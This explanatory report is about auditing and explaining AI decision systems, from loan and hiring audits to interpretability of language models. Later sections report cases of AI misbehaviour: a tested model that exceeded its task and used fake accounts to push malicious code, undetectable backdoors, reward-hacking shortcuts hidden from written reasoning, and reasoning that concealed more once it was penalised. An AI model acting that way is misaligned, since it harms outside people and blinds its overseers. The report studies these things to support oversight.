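### Surprising behaviour is harder to predict

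Operators need the most help with behaviour that common sense would not predict. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases, mainly from real conversations. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, a model misdescribed the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. The names of two items in the code, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

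A second, stronger model then read each conversation and predicted whether a proposed change would alter the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave it three tools that translate a model's internal signals into words or concepts, but none improved its predictions. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one led to the other. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide an odd habit. A planted habit leaves traces unrelated to the conversation, whereas an ordinary mistake comes from something in the conversation.

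Training on past results worked much better. The researchers trained two models on the results of tens of thousands of experiments testing whether a change altered the models' behaviour. Both then predicted their own responses to new changes about as well as the stronger outside model did. A different model trained on the same results did equally well, so this skill did not seem to depend on self-knowledge. These findings support Zhou and colleagues' proposal to train a separate predictor on a system's record instead of relying on its explanations.

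Training models to write explanations was less successful. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An operator with a capable monitoring model could be better off without these explanations.

### Predicting a model is different from deciding well with it

A caseworker who knows Patterned well can predict that it will refuse a self-employed tenant, but she may still approve the refusal if she doesn't know it is wrong. Simulation tests measure whether people can predict an output, but an operator also needs staff to recognise errors. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes the two ways people can fail at this, by following bad advice (over-reliance) or rejecting good advice (under-reliance).

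In the apartment experiments, the small readable model was the easiest to predict, but people followed its good advice no more closely than the good advice of the black box that used eight facts. On ordinary apartments, they would have made smaller errors by copying the model.

In a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI explained its advice made no clear difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues likewise found no benefit from adding explanations to an AI's predictions.

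Explanations can help in some cases and hurt in others, leaving an average effect of zero. In a 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. According to the research review in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people without expertise in the task are more prone to over-reliance because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct. The review also cites an experiment in which explanations of causes helped people notice that the AI was unreliable. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found that teaching people a system's limits beforehand can reduce over-reliance.

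These findings weaken the case for relying on human reviewers who have only an explanation to guard against a model's errors. But the experiments mostly counted correct answers, so they do not show that reviewers are useless. A caseworker may also help by hearing an objection or noticing that a rule is unlawful.

### Would an examiner do better?

Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 for five to eight minutes' work, whereas a bank examiner may have weeks, a statistics degree and the legal power to ask for more information. The size of the gains in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to what an examiner could achieve, and experts could gain more or less. The closest evidence on experts is the bathroom fault, which the researchers found by reading their own model.

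Participants in the tests may not run the model on the altered input, because that would give them the answer, but the examiner or anyone else with query access can. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that explanations matter most for questions that running the model can't settle, such as whether it behaved well only because it suspected a test. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, that is a reason to distrust it on questions that can't be checked this way.

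Most of the tasks were also small, such as yes-or-no questions about a few facts, even when the model was a large commercial one. And unlike a bank that expects a complaint, the researchers had no reason to favour a flattering explanation.

For developers and examiners, the evidence is strongest for explanations that reveal a single recognisable fault, such as the snow, and for small models they have time to read. Caseworkers who decide many files in a row would probably benefit more from a warning about unusual cases than from a display of weights. None of these experiments tested people like Miriam on their own refusals. The results suggest giving her a rule or threshold she can apply to her next application, because a fluent account of the decision may make her far more confident but hardly any better at predicting the outcome.

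## What can an audit find, and how much access does it need?

An examiner can find out how a model treats self-employed people by running it on their claims and counting the refusals, whereas the volunteers in those experiments had to guess from an explanation. How much she can find out depends on what the organisation lets her see, which usually depends on who she is working for.

### Who audits, and what they can demand

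In an internal audit, the provider's or operator's own staff examine the system. They can often see everything and fix a fault before it harms anyone. But as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?*, companies seldom share the results, and outsiders don't regard such audits as independent. Internal auditors also need their managers' support if colleagues are reluctant to cooperate.

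A hired audit firm is more independent, but it sees only what its contract allows, and its client may not have much to show it. For example, an employer that rents hiring software can hand over its own applicants' results, but the vendor has the model and the training data.

Regulators can use legal powers. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices before sale, and it can issue recalls, require new labels or withdraw its authorisation. For this reason, Rost rates its accountability as strong. He found no comparable body that monitors sentencing tools such as COMPAS across the American states.

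Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems. They can demand the source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Like Article 86, these powers cover only high-risk systems, so the authorities may have few systems to use them on before December 2027. The Act also provides for notified bodies, independent organisations that examine some systems before sale, but providers of credit, hiring and benefits systems will normally assess their own compliance.

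Journalists and academics who test a system uninvited cannot force a company to cooperate, but they can sometimes get data from a public body that uses the system. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain COMPAS scores from a Florida sheriff's office. It compared the scores with later arrests and found that the tool had a higher false-alarm rate for Black defendants. Researchers who test a private website, for example by creating fake job-seeker profiles, can break its terms of use. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking the terms is not by itself a crime under the main American hacking law, but the website can still close the accounts.

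### What queries can show

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor needs at least query access, because it provides evidence about the particular system under audit. Query access also works the same way for a scorecard and a neural network.

An auditor who can submit inputs to a model and see its outputs can run paired tests. She submits Miriam's application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. If the model is deterministic and the scores differ, the change of sex caused the difference, and she can establish this without examining any of the model's 500 trees. She could probably also detect the error in Patterned, the system that is wrong about everyone who is self-employed, by submitting a few pairs of claims that differ only in employment status. But she would have to think of testing employment status, because twenty yes-or-no facts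 allow more than a million different claims and she can try only a small fraction of them.

She can also test at random. Suppose she draws 300 past claims, runs the system on them and finds no wrong decisions. If the system fails on a share p of all claims, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5 per cent gives

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an auditor runs 300 tests and finds no failures, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. At any higher rate, she would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit.

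| Random tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A single failure in 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The head of the benefits office could use either figure to plan next month's work without knowing how the system reaches its decisions.

The calculation assumes that future claims will resemble the ones in the test. If only 1 per cent of past claims came from seasonal workers, the auditor's sample probably includes about three of them. A system that was wrong about 60 per cent of seasonal workers would still get all three right 6 per cent of the time. If a new law then raised seasonal workers' share of claims to 20 per cent, the system would get at least 12 per cent of all claims wrong, despite having passed its audit.

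The auditor must also be able to recognise a wrong decision, which is hard if nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Random tests don't protect against someone who is looking for a weakness. A fraudster who keeps applying until the bank approves an application will find failures far more often than an auditor testing at random.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. One such assumption is that next year's cases will resemble this year's. This is often reasonable for an ordinary decision system, and an auditor can check it by comparing the two years' cases, but it is much harder to defend for rare disasters or deliberate attacks.

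### Outcome records and the health-care algorithm

Sometimes an auditor could send millions of queries and still miss a serious fault. American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to find patients with complex needs who should get extra help, and they apply them to more than 200 million people, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one at a large academic hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically put forward those in the top 3 per cent for extra help.

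Race was not an input, so auditors could not have run a paired test that changed only a patient's race. The scores were also accurate in the sense the developer intended, because Black and white patients with the same score later had similar medical costs.

Obermeyer and his colleagues had the patients' medical records as well as their scores, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

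The disparity arose because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict health-care costs and treated high costs as a sign of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

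The records revealed the disparity, but to explain it, the team also needed to know what the algorithm was predicting. The explanation let them predict that other algorithms that use cost to measure need would probably have the same fault. A failure rate from random tests doesn't support that kind of prediction about other systems.

The developer confirmed the disparity in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. The explanation also suggested a remedy, and when the developer worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of cost and health instead, one measure of the bias fell by 84 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, so its figures may not apply elsewhere. The national check reduces this concern for that algorithm, but other developers' products still need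 their own audits.

### Documents, code and parameters

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inside access. "White-box" access covers the model's parameters and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

Documents help an auditor decide what to test. If she learns that the people who labelled the training examples were all young and urban, she can check how the model treats older and rural people. If she sees the developer's test results, she can concentrate on what the developer didn't test. Access to training data can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used datasets and found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

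Documentation is often poor. Verma and colleagues describe developers who work on several projects at once and see record-keeping as slow and optional. Even an auditor with a legal right to all the documentation may find that nobody recorded where the training data came from.

With the parameters, an auditor can search for failures directly instead of waiting for a random test to hit one. In a neural network, the gradient shows which small changes to an input would push the output towards a mistake. The second lender's 500 trees have no useful gradient, but the auditor can print all 7,500 questions. Suppose one of them singles out a postcode where one applicant in 10,000 lives. The probability that 3,000 random applications include anyone from there is

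1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

A text search for postcodes would find the question in a second. She could then go back to queries and test how much it affects the score.

Casper and colleagues also argue that querying a model can prove that it has a fault but never that it lacks one, whereas a thorough understanding of its computation can provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, a language model may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If an auditor could show that the model's internal signals did not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, she would have good reason to think it treated both alike. Casper and colleagues admit that the methods for understanding models this way are imperfect and that, when they wrote, thorough analyses had covered only simple tasks.

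Their argument for inside access is stronger on finding faults than on explaining decisions. They expect such access to produce better explanations, but the fox heat maps and the tools for reading a language model's internal signals did little to improve prediction, even though both used it.

For most systems that decide on loans or benefits, outcome records seem a better first request than parameters. Such records were enough to reveal the poor performance of Epic's sepsis model and the racial disparity in COMPAS. Access to a system's internals matters more when failures are rare, when someone may have hidden a fault, or when the system can do too many things to test one by one, as with outside reviews of AI laboratories' models.

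Companies object that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. The auditor can run her analysis on the company's servers and get back only the results, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar on-site work, with more than 300 experts who inspect nuclear sites in person. Contracts can also include penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who may carry more secrets than an auditor would.

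### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Under Local Law 144, an employer who uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

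The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool advances 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American federal agencies have long used, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

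Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can be badly misleading if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. But if the employer interviews the top 100, and 75 of them are men, the ratio for getting an interview is 0.33.

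Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and found several such weaknesses. One was missing data, since many applicants do not state their race or sex. Some invented figures show how much this can matter:

| | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated their sex | 250 of 500 | 225 of 500 | 0.90 |
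| Did not state it | 110 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 0.45 |
| All applicants | 360 of 700 | 275 of 700 | 0.76 |

The auditor sees only the first row and reports a ratio well above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 once the missing applicants are included.

The audits cover race and sex but not age or disability. They also do not test whether a tool picks people who can do the job, and a tool that chose candidates at random would get an impact ratio close to 1.

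### Why so few audits appeared

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each site, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders can't tell whether the employers that didn't publish broke the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. Two companies can use the same software but give its score different weights, so that only one needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

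Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, whereas auditors interviewed for a related study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but the law gives employers a financial reason to do so. A discrimination lawsuit built on a published ratio could cost far more than the maximum fine for one continuing violation, which is 1,500 dollars a day, or 547,500 dollars a year. A job-seeker who reads only the published audits could therefore form much too favourable a view of hiring software.

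Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's system for enforcing the law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also called the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

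By late 2026 the city was preparing to enforce the law more seriously. The department had more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had been head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that Levine can issue subpoenas and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. The city council had also passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which ordered a study of how such tools affect workers.

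Levine may get more employers to publish, but he can't use Local Law 144 to make them fix a biased tool. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that the department's guidance still said employers need not act on an audit's results. The law requires data on bias but doesn't ban biased tools. Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to notify people, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). A ban gives employers a stronger reason to change a biased tool, but somebody still needs data to show that the tool is biased.

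### Showing the auditor a different system

All this assumes that the auditor has tested the system the company really uses. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected a laboratory test. Researchers in West Virginia had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Uber had identified officials who were trying to catch its drivers working illegally, and shown them a version of its app with cars that did not exist.

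A lender could do the same by using a fair model for the auditor's queries and a biased one for customers. If it knew the test cases, it would not need a second model. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

How well an auditor can guard against this depends partly on how simple the model is. The scorecard for sleep apnoea adds points for five facts. An auditor who sees the total can ask for the score of a man under 60 with normal blood pressure and weight, then change one fact at a time. These six queries show her the points for every fact, so she can work out the scores for the other 18 kinds of patient. If the clinic later gives a patient a different score, she will know that it has changed the scorecard or entered the wrong data.

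A company with a more flexible model can keep every answer it gave the auditor and change the rest. In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang looked for queries whose answers would leave the company as little room as possible to do this. Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024) that if a company's models can fit any data, no choice of queries beats random sampling for estimating measures such as the gap in approval rates between two groups. Readable models therefore have an advantage in audits, separate from their use in explaining decisions to customers, because a few answers can determine all the others.

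An auditor can check whether a company uses the opaque model she tested by comparing that model's outputs with real decisions. She collects 300 decisions from customers, runs the same applications through the tested model, and looks for differences. If the company's real model decides 1 per cent of cases differently, the probability of finding at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The decisions should come from customers because a company willing to swap its model could also swap its records. The method works poorly with a model that the company retrains every month or that produces its outputs at random.

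In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, in theory, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it, a secret way of slightly altering any input to get the desired output. A dishonest contractor could build one into a bank's loan model and sell the secret to applicants. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody with query access and a realistic amount of computing power could find an input that revealed the backdoor. For certain kinds of model, even someone with the parameters and the training data could not detect it. Tests on ordinary applications would still show accurately how the model treats people who don't know the secret, but no audit of the finished model could rule out the fraud, so the bank would have to supervise the training.

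### Tying the audit to the model in use

The sealed commitments and zero-knowledge proofs that Kroll and colleagues proposed for benefit decisions can also connect an audit to later decisions:

1. Before the audit, the company publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor sends her test cases, and the company returns each output with a proof that the sealed model produced it.
3. After the audit, the company attaches the same kind of proof to every real decision.

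A tenant, or an organisation acting for him, can then check that his result came from the model the auditor tested, without learning the model's parameters. A company that secretly used a second model could not supply valid proofs for that model's decisions.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), by Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, extends the idea to training. The provider also seals the training data and proves that training on them produced the sealed model. An auditor can then ask, for example, what share of the training examples came from women, and receive an answer with a proof that it is correct. The auditor still has to trust that the sealed data are genuine.

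The proofs do not show that the inputs are correct either. If the bank records six inquiries for Miriam when she had four, the sealed model will correctly compute the wrong score, and the proof will be valid. Miriam has to check her data separately. The seal also covers only one version of the model, so each time the company retrains it, the new version needs a new commitment and at least a partial audit. Producing a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, and the amount rises with the model's size, so a proof is easier to justify for a scorecard than for a large language model.

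A regulator with a right to see the model can use a simpler method. The company files a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each version. An inspector arrives unannounced, checks that the model on the server matches the filed hash, and reruns some of last month's decisions. This requires more trust in the regulator but much less cryptography. A customer who suspects the regulator of being too close to the industry may still prefer cryptographic proofs.

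### Who pays the auditor, and what counts as a pass?

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with auditors of factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

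Local Law 144 forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but employers still choose and pay them. Nobody has repeated the Gujarat experiment with algorithm audits, and the correct result of an algorithm audit is harder to establish than the amount of smoke a factory emits. The experiment is still good evidence for assigning auditors centrally. A city or a regulator could try this at low cost by charging employers a fee and choosing auditors from a list.

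An honest auditor also needs to know what to measure. Verma and colleagues find that AI auditors have no agreed tools or metrics like those of financial auditors. This leaves auditors a lot of freedom, even under a law that prescribes a formula. Gerchick and colleagues warn that an auditor could try several datasets or versions of a tool and report the one with the best impact ratio. New York's rules let an employer pool its data with other customers of the same vendor, so its published ratio may mostly describe other companies' applicants. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, so the reports that Wright and colleagues studied omitted a fifth of all impact ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

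A standard could fix these choices before the auditor sees any results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial in advance. Gerchick and colleagues also want a central public archive and a common format for audits. They spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found that some employers had replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address. With both years' reports, a regulator could see whether a tool's ratio was falling and investigate before it reached 0.8.

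Standards have a drawback, since a vendor that knows the test can build its tool to pass it. Financial auditors deal with this by following common rules but choosing which transactions to check without telling the client beforehand. An algorithm auditor could do the same by publishing the metric and keeping the test cases secret.

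## Do these methods work on large language models and agents?

Secret test cases work best on a system that gives the same answer every time. An auditor who submits Miriam's application once as a woman's and once as a man's learns very little if the language model draws its words at random. Suppose the model approves Miriam 60 per cent of the time and an otherwise identical man 70 per cent. The auditor would have to run each version about 350 times to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance level.

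Language models are also used for tasks that have no fixed set of answers. A letter to a tenant can misstate a deadline, leave out the right of appeal or invent a rule, and someone has to decide which of these count as failures before they can be forecast. Open-ended text also makes attribution methods such as SHAP harder to apply. SHAP can divide one score among twelve inputs, but a 300-word letter comes from several hundred separate calculations, each of which uses all the words before it.

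Most operators rent a language model over the internet, and the provider can change it. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same questions in March and June 2023, and its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version, but usually only for a limited time.

Agents are harder still. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an office's database, which it can use over many steps without a person approving each one. A benefits office might use an agent to read a claim, look up the rent, write to the landlord and update the file. If each of 50 steps goes right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the task succeeds about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Agents can sometimes repair their own mistakes, which improves the odds, but an early mistake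 can lead an agent into a situation that nobody tested.

The same agent can behave quite differently when it repeats a task. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. If nine in 43 was the true rate, a tester who stopped after five runs had a fair chance of seeing nothing wrong:

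(34/43)⁵ ≈ 31%

Even 43 runs leave the rate uncertain, at anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

American bank regulators have left generative AI out of their guidance on models, but anyone who uses a language model still needs to know what to expect from it. The three main sources of evidence are the calculations inside the network, the reasoning the model writes, and its record on tests.

### Looking inside the network

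An engineer who has a language model's parameters can record every number inside it as it runs, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. A network's basic units, called neurons, seldom stand for just one thing. Anthropic's researchers found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons.

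To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activity of the neurons as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of neuron activities at one moment, each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. There may be millions of patterns, but training pushes nearly all the f values to zero, so only a few patterns describe any one moment. Researchers call the patterns features and work out what each one stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

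In 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set that feature to a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects, which shows that the feature affected the model's output and wasn't only correlated with it.

The next step is to find out how features affect one another, which researchers call tracing a circuit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it correctly with "Austin", and the researchers traced the main path:

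1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city.
3. Together, these activated features that favour the word "Austin".

If that account was right, replacing Texas with another state inside the network should change the answer. The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features recorded from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so the model used two paths at once even for this simple fact.

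That prediction succeeded, and it was more demanding than the ones the volunteers made with heat maps. But Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those explanations covered only a small part of what the model computed. One short prompt could take a person hours to analyze. The rewriting also loses information. When OpenAI's researchers passed GPT-4's internal activity through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

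In 2026 the field still had no agreed way to measure what share of a model's behaviour these methods work on. Some researchers had success with a quarter of the prompts they picked, but that figure does not measure the model's behaviour as a whole. The share is probably small, given that the tools Karvonen and colleagues tried for reading a model's internal signals did not improve predictions of surprising behaviour.

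The narrower task of detecting one thing, such as a harmful request, looks more promising. Researchers can train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, to do this. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful request. A probe doesn't explain how the model works, but an operator who wants a warning may not need an explanation. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a benefits office that rents its model doesn't have.

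### Reading what the model writes before it answers

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A caseworker could read this text because it is in ordinary language, but it may not match the model's calculation. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another calculated the last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the one, which they had not found in its calculation.

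That account came after the event. To test the reasoning that models write before they answer, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, faithful reasoning should include the hint. In their 2025 results, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25 per cent of such cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. They also trained models on tasks that offered an improper shortcut to a high score. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six sets of tasks it appeared in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

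The problem is much milder with ordinary questions. Also in 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Some models answered yes to both, with plausible reasoning each time. This happened in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

The two sets of figures are compatible because Chen and colleagues counted only the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Together, they mean that no single percentage describes how faithful a model's reasoning is. Google DeepMind and METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, both found in 2025 that a model's written reasoning is far more informative when the model cannot solve the task without writing out the steps. An applicant's postcode can influence a loan decision without any written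 steps, so the reasoning may be least reliable about the sort of bias a regulator is looking for.

Training can also make the reasoning less faithful. In October 2026 Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), along with a longer technical document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google described a small training run, not part of any model it released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

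| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its wording would have thought the problem was more than half solved, when it was getting worse. If the signs of shortcuts rose in step with the shortcuts themselves, then there were roughly 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not disclose rose from 11 to about 46 (126 × 0.364), while the number it disclosed fell from 89 to 80.

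In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was a single small run, but OpenAI's researchers had described the same effect in March 2025 after deliberately penalising a model's reasoning. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning. Exposing reasoning to a grader may not be rare. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic disclosed, in its risk report of August 2026, that grading during training had put pressure on the written reasoning.

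A government could accidentally cause the same damage by fining providers whenever a model's reasoning mentioned a shortcut, because the easiest way to comply would be to train the model not to mention shortcuts. It would do better to ask each provider whether training rewarded or punished the model's reasoning, and to have someone measure faithfulness again for every new version. Measurements can still come after a model's release. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not exist yet.

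Written reasoning is still useful for forecasting, much as models' explanations of their own answers improved predictions on average. But an operator shouldn't take the absence of a warning in that reasoning as reassurance.

### Forecasting success from what a task demands

An operator can also try to predict which new tasks a model will get right without examining its internals. How hard people find a task is only a partial guide, because a model that can do hard sums may still fail at easy ones. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou, who had also led *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, and colleagues tested three families of language models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The larger models were more accurate overall, and all the models failed more often on questions that people find hard. But even on the easiest questions, people could not trust the answers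 without checking them. The newer models also gave wrong answers to many questions that older ones had avoided, and people checking the answers often missed the errors.

For the benefits office, this would rule out the simplest arrangement, in which the model handles the easy claims and caseworkers take the rest.

Later work suggests that part of the trouble was measuring difficulty on a single scale. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in April 2026, use 18. Their method has four steps:

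1. A rubric for each scale describes how much of something a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Some scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, others cover knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.
2. A language model applies the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.
3. The researchers run each model under study on the questions and find, for each scale, the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. That level is the model's ability on the scale.
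4. They train a random forest to predict the model's success on a question from its 18 ratings and from how hard the answer is to guess.

If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the forecast is that the model will fail, because the question demands more of the second ability than the model has. The scales also make some odd failures less surprising. Ten simple additions are no harder than one for a person who takes care, but a model that gets each one right 98 per cent of the time will get all ten right only 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent, of the time. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the researchers also use the scales to explain conflicting claims about whether AI can reason, since the tests behind those claims demanded very different levels of the same abilities.

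Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 15 models and report the AUC, the measure that Epic's sepsis model did badly on. Here, the AUC is the probability that a question the model gets right received a higher forecast probability of success than one it gets wrong. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probability and the actual share of successes.

| Questions to forecast | AUC | Calibration error |
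|---|---|---|
| From tasks the predictor had trained on | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

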